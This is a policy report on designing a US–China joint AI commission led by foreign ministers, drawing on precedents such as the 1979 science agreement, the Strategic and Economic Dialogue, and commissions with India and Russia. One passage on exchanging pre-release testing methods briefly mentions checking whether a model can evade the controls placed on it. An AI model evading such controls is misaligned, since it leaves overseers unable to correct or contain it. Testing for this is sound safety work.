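# A US–China joint commission on AI led by foreign ministers: precedents and design options

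## What a joint commission is and who would sit on one

A joint commission is a standing body that two governments create by agreement and that meets regularly to carry out that agreement. The United States and China hold official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), with the US Treasury leading the American side, but they have no joint commission on AI.

The United States and China have a dialogue, meaning scheduled talks that need not produce or administer any obligation. They also plan an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to warn the other of a dangerous event. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed both in Washington in September 2026. The White House named the talks the US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and said their purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree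 to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

The SI Dialogue has no limits or projects to administer. A joint commission led by the two foreign ministers would need an agreement that gave it some, and it would have different members.

### Forms of contact, from hotline to inspectors

The simplest arrangement is a hotline, which only carries messages and leaves each government to decide on its own what to do. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, and President Obama used it on October 31, 2016, to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election, according to War on the Rocks (2026). In 1987 Washington and Moscow added Nuclear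 Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices in the US State Department and the Soviet Ministry of Defense that handled such messages.

Hotlines are one kind of confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build. Advance notice of a military exercise is another. A government can drop these measures with few consequences. War on the Rocks notes that Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

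Officials in a dialogue can do little more than talk, set the date of the next meeting, agree on wording or send a proposal to their leaders. If one side later ignores what its officials said, the other side has no clause to cite.

A joint commission is based on a written text and can take decisions under it. It can approve a programme of work, create or close working groups, settle the meaning of an unclear clause and recommend amendments. A commission with only two members needs both to agree to every decision. Such bodies usually have little or no staff of their own, and each government lends officials from its ministries.

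The strongest form is a treaty body with inspectors, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors enter nuclear plants and compare what they find with what the state has declared. Its board of governors can vote to find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, and can report the case to the UN Security Council. The state under inspection cannot veto that finding, because many other governments sit on the board. Two governments acting alone cannot reproduce this arrangement. They can give each other's inspectors a right of entry, but a dispute over what the inspectors saw goes back to a body in which each side can block the other.

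A body's title is a poor guide to whether it is a joint commission or a dialogue. In May 2026 Trump and Xi chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade manages trade in non-sensitive goods and has already agreed on recommendations for tariffs, which makes it close to a joint commission. The Board of Investment is described as a forum for discussing investment issues, which would make it a dialogue.

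### One cycle of a commission's work

The cycle starts with a founding text, which sets out the subject, the chairs, how often they meet and what they may decide. How far it is legally binding depends on the form the governments choose. Skipping this stage leaves practical questions open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Governments would normally settle both points in a founding text. Even with one, a body can take months to hold its first meeting. The leaders chartered the Board of Trade in May and put it into operation in September, but it first met, by video, on November 13, according to China's commerce ministry and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,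 tech disputes linger*.

Each government names a co-chair. The co-chairs have equal standing, and each answers for their whole government, including ministries that would rather not take part. Co-chairs of ministerial rank might meet once a year, usually in alternating capitals, while deputies handle the work between meetings.

Officials and specialists do most of the work, in working groups. The Board of Trade has one on barriers to farm trade, and a commission on AI might have one for testing methods and another for incident reports. Working groups can also continue after the principals leave. After Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20, 2026, a working group was due to continue the next day, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to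 set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit that followed mattered, despite producing no breakthrough, because it established working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

The deputies negotiate an agenda before each full meeting, and either side can keep a subject off it. After the New York talks, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that American export controls had not been on the agenda for AI, The Business Times reported. That was a large omission, because these controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

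The meeting ends with agreed minutes, a single record that both co-chairs approve, whereas a readout is one government's own account. After the September summit, China's readout included the principle that AI must stay under human control, while the American one announced the SI Dialogue and the incident channel. A clearer example came in November, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. Without a shared record, officials in either capital can later forget the understanding or remember it differently.

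The minutes of each meeting list every task with the ministry responsible and a deadline, and the next meeting starts with a review of that list. Each country does much of this work at home, under its own law. For example, the Board of Trade's consensus on easier tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction is a set of recommendations that the two governments must still put into effect. Similarly, an AI commission could only recommend rules for private companies, and the two governments would have to put them into effect.

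### Why the rank of foreign minister matters

On the American side, moving the chair from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to Secretary of State Marco Rubio would not lower the chair's standing. The Secretary of State is the first cabinet member in the line of presidential succession, and the Treasury Secretary is next.

Having foreign ministers lead the commission would bring one legal convenience. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), they can conclude a treaty by virtue of their office, as heads of state and heads of government can. A treasury secretary or vice premier normally needs written authority, called "full powers". Governments issue these easily enough, so the rule is a reason to involve foreign ministers when there is something to sign, but a weaker reason to have them run the work afterwards.

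China has separate state and Communist Party ranks, and party rank matters more. In the state, the foreign minister sits on the State Council, China's cabinet, and ranks below the vice premiers. In the party, the Central Foreign Affairs Commission sets the direction of foreign policy, and the head of its office, rather than the foreign minister, is China's top diplomat.

Wang Yi has held both posts, which makes the difference between them easy to miss. He became foreign minister in 2013, joined the party's Politburo in 2022 and became foreign minister again after his successor, Qin Gang, was removed, according to *Fakta om Wang Yi*, a Norwegian profile from Teknisk Ukeblad. In between, different people held the two posts. In May 2023, US National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan held two days of talks in Vienna with Wang, who was then head of the party office and no longer foreign minister.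 The title of the White House's *National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Meets with Chinese Communist Party Politburo Member* (2023) gives only Wang's party rank. By October, Wang had both titles, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2023).

Wang Yi still held both his ministry and party posts in 2026. *Wang Yi Has a Phone Call with U.S. Secretary of State* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, used his title of foreign minister for a June 30 call with Rubio. *China's top diplomat meets deputy secretary of Iran SNSC* (2026), a Xinhua report in Global Times, used his party title for a November meeting with an Iranian security official. An agreement that made "the foreign ministers" co-chairs would therefore seat a very senior figure for as long as Wang keeps both posts. If Beijing separated them again, as it did in 2023,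 the same wording would seat the junior of the two officials.

Vice premiers lead economic talks for China, and He Lifeng is in charge of economic and trade affairs with the United States. The first AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of these trade consultations, a commerce ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng and Bessent co-chaired it, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News, and the two sides set the next round for November 27, 2026. A commission under the foreign ministers would therefore take AI talks away from a vice premier. The loss of rank is small while Wang is in post, since he and He Lifeng both sit on the Politburo, but officials in the ministries under He Lifeng might still resent losing responsibility for the talks.

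Even with foreign ministers leading the commission, other agencies would control parts of AI policy. The US Commerce Department administers the export rules for chips, and in China the Cyberspace Administration registers generative AI services. Both would need seats in the working groups. Foreign ministers also handle the rest of the US–China relationship. At the October 2023 meeting, Sullivan and Wang discussed the war between Israel and Hamas, Russia's war against Ukraine, the South China Sea and Taiwan. A co-chair with that portfolio has the authority to trade concessions across subjects, but a crisis in any one of them can get an AI commission meeting cancelled.

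### Compute, frontier models, verification and inspection

Four terms come up wherever governments discuss limits on AI.

Compute is the calculation used to train or run an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. If a company trains a model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) on 10,000 chips, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run takes about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount above which developers must declare a run, accept monitoring of it or refrain from it.

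A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability yet reached. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but no longer is. An agreement that used the term without defining it by a number or a test would therefore cover different systems every year.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. For example, American analysts might compare satellite pictures of a Chinese data centre's cooling plant and power lines with the number of chips China had declared there. They would be using national technical means (a state's own satellites and sensors), so nobody would have to enter China.

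Inspection is a form of verification in which each party's people enter the other's sites under agreed rules. Chinese inspectors might visit a data centre in Texas, compare the number of chip racks with the American declaration, and check that the seals they left on their last visit were intact. American inspectors would do the same in China.

### Three tasks for a joint body

Much of the disagreement about what the two countries should build comes from treating three jobs as one, though each requires different staff and a different amount of trust.

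The least demanding task is warning of incidents. It requires each government to keep a duty officer available at all hours, and both to agree on what counts as an incident. A government has to reveal only that something has gone wrong, not how its systems work, although even that admission can be embarrassing or useful to a rival.

Exchanging knowledge is more demanding. The specialists would be people who test models, and they would share their methods, such as how to find out before release whether a model can help an attacker or evade the controls placed on it. The working group would have to separate what is harmless to share from what would show a competitor where one's own models are weak.

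In a speech on November 10, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the SI Dialogue to include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release, and he confirmed the plan for a direct line for serious incidents. Neither task strictly needs a joint commission, since a dialogue with competent working groups could handle the exchange on testing and a staffed channel could handle incidents.

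Administering limits on AI would require a standing body to receive declarations, arrange inspections, hear complaints and revise the limits as the technology changes. The present arrangements contain no limits and, according to War on the Rocks, no means of verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks argues that arms control for AI is probably out of reach because the technology has both civilian and military uses, cheating would be hard to detect, and neither power wants to restrict itself while the military value of AI is so uncertain. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Under that position, a joint commission could start work on warnings and testing methods immediately, but it would have no limits to administer until an American president agreed to some.

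## The science and technology commission since 1979

A 1979 agreement between the United States and China, still in force, provides for a joint commission on science and technology. The commission is the closest precedent the two countries have for a joint commission on AI, but science officials chair it, not foreign ministers, and the two governments excluded AI from its scope in December 2024.

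President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, signed the Agreement on Cooperation in Science and Technology in Washington on January 31, 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. The United States wanted closer ties with China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). Presidents have been able to sign and renew the agreement on their own authority because it is not a treaty that needs the Senate's consent. Members of Congress who objected to it have had to rely on spending laws and reporting rules.

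### How the commission works

Under Article 10 of the *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange* (1979; full text from the USC US-China Institute), each government names a co-chair and its own members of the commission. The commission plans and monitors joint work and recommends new programmes to both governments. It can create working groups, and the two sides can change approved projects between its meetings. The 1979 text gave it no inspectors and no procedure for settling disputes.

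Each government also appoints an office as its executive agent to coordinate its side's work. The American agent is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The Chinese agent was the State Scientific and Technological Commission and is now the Ministry of Science and Technology. The heads of these two offices lead the full meetings. Article 10 calls for a meeting every year, alternating between the two countries, but the Congressional Research Service found that full meetings typically take place every two years, with a smaller secretariat meeting in the years between. The State Department negotiates and oversees the agreement but does not chair the commission.

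Most of the practical work happens between individual agencies. Articles 4 and 5 of the main agreement encourage them to conclude their own accords, which can specify the subject, procedures, funding and ownership of inventions. The US Department of Energy and its Chinese counterpart concluded the first, the *Accord Implementing Cooperation in High Energy Physics* (American Presidency Project, 1979), on the same day as the main agreement. By 2024 the agencies had about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements, with the most at the departments of Agriculture, Energy, and Health and Human Services. No agency has to start a project, and every project depends on available funds. An AI commission could copy this arrangement, with a short agreement between the governments and separate protocols between the offices that test models.

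Renewal is less secure because, under Article 11, the agreement lapses after five years unless both governments agree to extend it. Science officials have usually signed the extensions. President George W. Bush's science adviser, John Marburger, signed the one announced in the State Department's *United States and the People's Republic of China Renew Science and Technology* (2006), and his successor, John Holdren, signed the next with China's science minister, Wan Gang, in January 2011.

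The agreement had lapsed once before the recent disputes. It ended on October 26, 2017, and three months later the two governments signed a six-month extension backdated to October 27, according to the protocol in the State Department's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018). Article 11 protects agency accords if the main agreement ends, but some agencies had written theirs to expire with it, so the governments had to extend those too.

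### Folic acid, clean energy and the ownership of inventions

Supporters of the agreement often cite a study of folic acid, a B vitamin that helps prevent severe malformations of a baby's brain or spine, known as neural tube defects. In 1993 China's health ministry began a campaign in 21 counties of three provinces. Women who were preparing for marriage or newly pregnant joined a monitoring system, and health workers advised all of them to take 400 micrograms of folic acid a day until the end of the first trimester. The cohort grew to 247,831 women, according to *Preconception Hemoglobin Concentration and Risk of Low Birth Weight and Small-for-Gestational-Age*, a later study that used its records. Ethics boards at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and at Peking University approved the project.

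Berry, Li and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1999. In the northern province, neural tube defects affected 4.8 of every 1,000 pregnancies among women who took no folic acid, and 1.0 among women who took it around the time of conception. In the two southern provinces, the rates were 1.0 and 0.6.

The women were not randomly assigned to take the pills. All of them received the same advice, so those who took the pills may have differed in other ways from those who did not. *Effects of vitamin and mineral supplementation during pregnancy*, a systematic review, excluded the paper because of its design. But other research supports the finding, including a review cited in *Socioeconomic inequality in periconceptional folic acid supplementation in China*, which put the reduction in risk at 72%. China included folic acid for rural women in its public health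 services under a reform that began in 2009.

The US–China Clean Energy Research Center had a more disputed record. The US Department of Energy and China's science ministry created it in 2009 to run for ten years, and more than 1,000 people from American universities, national laboratories and companies took part. Officials on both sides praised its technical advances. But the Congressional Research Service reported that a number of American firms complained that the centre aimed to bring new technologies to market without protecting the American inventions behind them, and that it helped Chinese competitors in fields such as electric vehicles. The folic acid study avoided this problem because its main product was public knowledge about a cheap vitamin.

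Ownership of inventions also exposed a weakness in the commission's leadership. Mark Cohen, a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, described the problem in *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (China IPR, 2025). The science agreement required the two sides to share rights fairly, but Chinese regulations on imported technology gave any improvement to whoever made it, usually the Chinese partner when the work was done in China. The State Council had issued those regulations, and they outranked an agreement the science ministry had negotiated, so the ministry could not fix the conflict itself.

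A new intellectual property annex in 2018 avoided the conflict by having the two sides negotiate ownership and letting visiting researchers settle their own rights. China revised the regulations in March 2019, a year after the United States challenged them at the World Trade Organization. An AI commission could face the same difficulty if its Chinese co-chair agreed to something another ministry or the State Council had already ruled out.

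### Congress and the Wolf Amendment

In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman and critic of China's human rights record, added a clause to that year's spending law. The clause, known as the Wolf Amendment, barred NASA and OSTP from using federal money for bilateral activities with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorised them. For the commission, the limits on OSTP mattered more than the better-known limits on NASA, because OSTP's director is the American co-chair.

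In May 2011 OSTP officials met Chinese officials in Washington for talks on innovation policy and for the broader Strategic and Economic Dialogue. They spent about $3,500 on discussions and a dinner, according to SpaceNews. Two legal opinions that autumn disagreed on whether the law allowed the spending.

The first opinion, the Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of the Office of Science and Technology* (September 19, 2011), argued that the clause was unconstitutional where it barred OSTP from certain diplomatic work for the president. The Constitution gives the president authority over foreign relations, and the opinion held that Congress could not remove part of that authority through a spending law. Holdren, then OSTP's director, said that the department had advised his staff to keep attending such meetings.

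The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, disagreed. In *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011), published on October 11, its lawyers found that OSTP had violated both the clause and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not provided for the purpose. One of those lawyers, Thomas Armstrong, presented the finding to a House subcommittee in November (Armstrong 2011, *Office of Science and Technology Policy*). Wolf demanded that Holdren publicly admit his error.

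GAO works for Congress and the Justice Department works for the president, so neither could make the other accept its reading of the clause. Later spending laws kept versions of the clause but allowed activities if the agency certified in advance that they posed no risk of passing sensitive technology to China. The 2011 clause named NASA and OSTP but not the State Department, so its wording would not have covered a commission under the Secretary of State. Congress could still write a new clause for an AI body.

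Congress required the State, Defense and Commerce departments and the Central Intelligence Agency to report every two years on how the agreement benefited China's economy and military. It repealed this requirement in 2016. Bills in the 2023–24 Congress would have required the State Department to notify Congress 30 days before any renewal.

### The dispute over renewal

The agreement was due to expire on August 27, 2023. That June, Representative Elise Stefanik and other Republicans urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to let it end. They cited joint projects between the US Department of Agriculture and Chinese institutions, including the analysis of drone images for irrigation, which could also have military uses, according to VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*.

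The Biden administration chose to renegotiate the agreement and used short extensions to allow time for talks. The two governments signed the first extension, the *Scientific and technical cooperation* (2023) protocol, on August 31, and agreed to another six months in February 2024. The second extension expired on August 27, 2024, and nothing replaced it for three and a half months. On December 13 they signed a protocol in Beijing that extended the agreement for five years, backdated to August 27, so it runs until August 2029.

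Critics of renewal argued that China had gained far more than the United States. ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* reported that Representative Andy Barr described the cooperation as a historic outpouring of American expertise to Chinese scientists. Some evidence suggested an imbalance. In 2017 American patent officials found that China had commercialised more than 400 Chinese patents from projects under the agreement, with no commercial benefit to the United States. In 2023 about 124,350 Chinese graduate students were studying in the United States, compared with 469 American students in China.

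Critics also considered China an unreliable partner. It had reportedly withheld influenza strains that the United States needed for vaccines, and in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Representative John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected to the timing of the renewal, calling it an attempt to tie the hands of the incoming Trump administration (McKenzie 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*).

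Many scientists thought the United States would lose more by leaving. More than 1,000 American scientists and scholars signed a letter asking for an extension, according to China Daily (2024), a state newspaper. Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy made the fullest case in *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, written for CSIS, a Washington think tank. They noted that Chinese scientists had become American researchers' most frequent foreign co-authors by 2015, so knowledge now travelled in both directions. Working together also let Americans see what Chinese laboratories were doing. They credited the cooperation with better influenza surveillance, help in containing HIV in China and the prevention of millions of birth defects.

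Seligsohn and Kennedy also cited research finding that reduced contact with China since 2018 had hurt American scientific productivity, and that work with other countries had not replaced it. This is good evidence that scientific contact is valuable, but weaker evidence for the agreement itself, which was in force for most of that period and did not prevent the decline. They linked the decline to federal investigations of researchers and to worsening relations. The critics' patent figure is also limited as evidence about the agreement, because it predates the 2018 intellectual property annex.

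Both sides of the argument cite influenza, and both accounts can be true. The agreement gave scientists a way to exchange virus samples and data, but it could not make China send a particular strain. A commission that exchanged information on AI incidents would have the same limit unless its founding text required some reports.

### What changed in December 2024

The protocol restricts cooperation to basic research between government agencies. Its fields include weather, oceanography and geology. The State Department gave tsunami warnings, influenza data, air quality and pest control as examples of useful work. The 1979 text had also encouraged contacts between universities and other institutions. China had long read it as support for scientific cooperation of every kind, while the US government had thought it covered only the government's own work.

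American agencies must now get approval before starting a project with a Chinese agency. If the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration wants to share ocean data, for example, it sends a proposal to the State Department, and other agencies then examine it in a review led by the White House. The protocol also adds a procedure for disputes and lets a party cancel projects if the other acts in bad faith, State Department officials told VOA; the founding text had neither provision.

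A new annex on data calls for transparency and reciprocity and gives agencies a way to exchange government data if they choose to. American negotiators wanted it because China's 2021 Data Security Law had made research with Chinese data harder. VOA noted that the protocol left unclear what protection American researchers would have if they took Chinese data out of China.

The provisions on researcher safety respond to American fears that China might detain visiting scientists or stop them from leaving. The promise to help people and equipment enter and leave promptly was already in Article 7 in 1979. The new part is a clause against arbitrary detention, harassment and exit bans in connection with joint work. It is fairly weak because it states that neither side "should" do these things, whereas a firm obligation would normally use "shall".

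Cohen also found a problem in the Chinese version. The English text makes joint work subject to each country's "laws and regulations", but the Chinese text uses a word for lower-ranking rules in place of "regulations". He worried that a junior Chinese body could use this to bring back the old terms on who owns inventions. He still judged the revised agreement, which he called "a narrow and weak bridge", to be better than none. Negotiators of an AI agreement would need to check words such as "incident" and "frontier model" carefully in both languages.

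### What the exclusion means for AI

The State Department said that the agreement does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, which ABC News reported include AI and quantum computing. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), in the Chinese state weekly *Beijing Review*, gave the same account and added semiconductors. *Decades-Old Research Pact Survives China-U.S. Tensions* (Xu, Zeng and Wang, 2025) reported that some observers thought the new restrictions could hinder collaboration, while others expected little effect on fields such as AI.

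Because of the exclusion, the commission could not run a joint programme to build AI systems. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers joint work on safety tests, because testing a model for dangerous abilities is different from developing it. But a test can also show a developer what to improve, so officials in the White House review would have reason to refuse it.

The restriction to government agencies is a second obstacle because private companies build the leading American models. Cohen criticised the restriction generally, because private participants are often more exposed than officials when politics turns hostile. In AI, it would also exclude the people who know the most about the systems. To include companies, the two governments would have to amend the science agreement or write a separate one.

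So far the two countries have kept AI separate from the science commission. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed the AI dialogue and the incident channel among the results of the September summit but did not mention the commission.

There is also no public sign that the commission has met since the renewal. ECNS's *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), a Chinese survey of scientific exchanges published in May, covered the renewed agreement, student programmes and Track II talks (unofficial meetings between experts) but no commission meeting. A low-level session could have gone unreported. Even so, CSIS described government-to-government science as highly constrained in 2025, and press reports in April that year suggested the State Department would close the office responsible for science agreements. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who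 would co-chair the AI commission, opposed renewing the cooperation as a senator.

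## Dialogues led by foreign ministers and other cabinet members

American secretaries of state have led two regular dialogues with China and fuller commissions with India and Russia. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue met every year of Barack Obama's presidency. The Diplomatic and Security Dialogue, which took over part of its work under Donald Trump, met only twice. These bodies got dozens of agencies to work through a common agenda, but there is much less evidence that the governments kept the promises they announced.

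### The Strategic and Economic Dialogue

Obama and China's president, Hu Jintao, set up the dialogue in 2009 by adding a diplomatic track to an economic forum. That forum had met five times between 2006 and 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED)*. The new mandate covered almost any bilateral, regional or global question that affected the two countries' economic or strategic interests.

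In the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the Treasury Secretary met a vice premier on the economic track, and the Secretary of State met a state councillor on the strategic track. A state councillor ranked above the foreign minister, so no serving Chinese foreign minister chaired either track. Hillary Clinton and Dai Bingguo led the strategic track in 2012 as special representatives of their presidents, according to the U.S. State Department's *Joint Statement on the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (2012). John Kerry and Yang Jiechi later replaced them.

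The meetings grew very large. About 400 Chinese officials, including 13 ministers and 40 vice ministers, came to Washington for the seventh round in 2015. With that many people and only a couple of days, officials had to agree on most of the results beforehand.

The dialogue produced concrete results on climate change and exchange rates. In 2013 a climate working group under the dialogue began joint projects on subjects such as heavy vehicles and power grids, and its work helped prepare the emissions targets that Obama and Xi Jinping announced together in November 2014. The U.S. Treasury's *2015 U.S. China Strategic and Economic Dialogue U.S. Fact Sheet* (2015) records China's commitment that year to move towards a more flexible, market-determined exchange rate and to limit intervention in the currency market.

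The eighth and last round took place in Beijing in June 2016. When Trump and Xi met at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, in April 2017, they agreed on four dialogues instead. These covered diplomacy and security, economics, law enforcement and cybersecurity, and social and cultural exchanges, according to the Vivekananda International Foundation, an Indian think tank. The economic dialogue met once, that July, and produced no joint statement.

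### What became of the promises

The officials in charge said the dialogue worked. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2014) reported that the two governments had reviewed the "successful implementation" of the previous year's results. Wang Yang, the vice premier who chaired the economic track in 2016, was more measured. He counted more than 60 outcomes on his track but said the two sides had not removed all their differences and could not, according to a transcript from the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2016).

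The Diplomat (2016) reported that many international observers saw few concrete results, particularly on China's militarisation of the South China Sea. But Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, thought the 2016 outcomes document reflected extensive cooperation on many issues. Both views can be right, because two governments can reach many small agreements while neither will discuss a serious dispute in detail.

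It was hard to tell whether China had kept its exchange-rate commitment. Seven weeks after the 2015 round, its central bank gave market prices more influence over the daily rate and let the renminbi fall by almost 2 percent, which fitted the commitment. When the currency kept falling, the bank spent heavily from its reserves to support it, which seemed to go against the commitment. The two governments had not agreed on how much intervention was too much, so each could defend its own reading. A promise to test AI models "adequately" before release would cause the same argument unless the text named the tests.

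Other outcomes were only agreements to negotiate. At the 2013 round, China agreed to negotiate an investment treaty on American terms, which meant that the treaty would cover every sector China did not list as an exception. American officials considered this a breakthrough, but the two sides had no treaty when Obama left office.

Even the climate work depended on who was president. The two countries formally joined the Paris climate agreement together in September 2016, and nine months later Trump announced that the United States would leave it. The dialogue was best at producing results that both presidents already wanted, and it could not hold a later president to them.

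### The Diplomatic and Security Dialogue

The new security dialogue was smaller and gave the armed forces a larger role. Secretary of State Rex Tillerson and Defense Secretary James Mattis hosted the first round in Washington on June 21, 2017. Yang Jiechi led the Chinese side, accompanied by General Fang Fenghui, chief of the military's Joint Staff Department. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *First China-US Diplomatic and Security Dialogue Held in Washington D.C* (2017) named Yang as the only Chinese co-chair and listed Fang among those attending, so Fang did not have equal standing with Mattis.

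CCAS's *China-US* lists the American priorities as North Korea's nuclear programme, the South China Sea, the campaign against Islamic State, and military contacts that could reduce risk. Lawfare reported that the South China Sea featured less than expected.

The round produced a statement in which both governments promised a "constructive, pragmatic, and effective" military relationship. In August, Fang and the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Joseph Dunford, signed an agreement in Beijing to hold regular talks between their staffs. Fang lost his post within weeks and later went to prison for corruption.

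The other main result was a promise to work through the United Nations towards a Korean Peninsula without nuclear weapons. The China Project covered the talks under the headline *No results on North Korea at U.S.-China security dialogue* (2017). That was too harsh in hindsight, because China voted for tougher UN sanctions in August and September. But North Korea had tested long-range missiles and a nuclear device in the meantime, and those tests probably did more to change China's position than one day of talks in Washington.

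The governments planned the second round for Beijing in October 2018 but postponed it amid disputes over Taiwan, American sanctions on the Chinese military and a near-collision between two warships. They held it in Washington on November 9. Mike Pompeo had replaced Tillerson by then, and General Wei Fenghe, the defence minister, came with Yang. At the closing press conference, Yang told the United States to stop sending ships and aircraft close to islands that China claims, and the Americans defended the patrols. Mattis resigned in December, and the governments held no further rounds.

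### Kissinger's commission with India

In New Delhi in October 1974, Henry Kissinger and India's external affairs minister, Y. B. Chavan, signed an agreement to create the US–India Joint Commission. Unlike the dialogues with China, it was a full commission, with a founding agreement and two foreign ministers in charge. Relations had been poor since 1971, when the United States sided with Pakistan in its war with India. In a cable that the State Department later declassified, Kissinger reported to Washington that the Indians wanted to turn the new relationship into "specific, material forms of cooperation".

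The ministers divided the work among three subcommissions, on economics and commerce, science and technology, and education and culture. In January 1975 Kissinger called in the three American chairs and asked them for "the maximum possible relationship", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He expected less from economics than from science and education, and he wanted to bring in people and money from outside government. One of the chairs, Robert Goheen, was himself from outside government and had been president of Princeton University.

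The economic subcommission's early work was modest. Ministers told the Rajya Sabha (1975), the upper house of India's parliament, that the American delegation had given India a list of products it hoped to sell there and that both sides had agreed to exchange information about markets and regulations. The officials also went through the parts of the US Trade Act of 1974 that mattered most to India. Congress had just passed that law, so the subcommission could only explain it to the Indians, not change it.

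In February 1975 the United States lifted its ten-year-old arms embargo on South Asia, which allowed weapons sales to Pakistan. India objected strongly but did not abandon the commission, and Kissinger publicly called Chavan's response restrained. The two countries later built a larger structure of the same kind. According to the Indian Embassy in Washington, a science commission and a counterterrorism working group met alongside the 2012 Strategic Dialogue between Clinton and her Indian counterpart, S. M. Krishna.

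### The commission with Russia

Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, created the Bilateral Presidential Commission in July 2009 as part of an attempt to repair relations after Russia's war with Georgia. The presidents formally headed it, while Clinton and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov coordinated it. Their deputies kept in touch with the working groups between meetings. By the end of 2009 it had 19 groups, on subjects from defence to farming, according to a history of the period by Steven Pifer (2015), a former American ambassador to Ukraine.

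The new commission's designers had studied earlier failures. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), a Washington think tank, found that previous US–Russian bodies had suffered from rigid bureaucracy and distrust, and had relied more on friendships between leaders than on institutions. The new commission made named individuals responsible for each result. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) later suggested that the commission might therefore outlast one presidential term.

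The coordinators also issued joint reports in wording that both governments had approved, which the US–China dialogues did not always manage. Russell's *US-Russia Bilateral Commission Report to Presidents* (2015), an internal State Department email from May 2011, contains the text of one such report, which recorded more than 150 meetings and exchanges in a year. That total shows how busy the officials were but is weak evidence of what they achieved.

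The forecast was right in one respect, because the commission continued after Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in 2012 and after Kerry succeeded Clinton in 2013. That June, Obama and Putin added a working group on threats to computer networks. But in March 2014 Russia annexed Crimea, and Washington suspended the commission's projects. About 20 working groups stopped, including many whose subjects had nothing to do with Ukraine. A Russian trade official said he hoped the work would resume as soon as possible, but it did not resume.

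During the same crisis, American and Russian inspectors continued to visit each other's nuclear bases under the New START treaty, which had its own commission, and the hotline stayed open. Washington could suspend the presidential commission with little consequence because no treaty required its meetings and no American security interest depended on them. An AI commission led by foreign ministers would be just as easy to suspend if it only ran projects. It would be safer if it administered limits that both sides wanted to keep. Keeping the incident channel independent of the commission would add further protection.

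### What the ministers could and could not do

Ministers could deal with a political crisis that a technical agency could not have handled. The 2012 round of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue opened in Beijing a day after Chen Guangcheng, a blind activist lawyer, left the US embassy, where he had taken refuge. He then said he wanted to leave China. The meeting went ahead, and Clinton raised his case with Dai during the round while their diplomats arranged for him to study in the United States.

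They could also make ministries cooperate. A special representative of the president can ask for 13 ministers to travel to another country, whereas a science agency has no power to summon them. Regular meetings also help officials get to know each other, so they can act faster in an emergency, though this benefit is hard to measure.

Their authority over other parts of government was limited, though. Kerry and Yang spent the two days of the 2016 round discussing how to manage differences, but neither commanded his country's military. On the last day, a Chinese fighter intercepted an American reconnaissance plane over the East China Sea, allegedly coming within 100 feet of it.

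### The economic alternative of 2026

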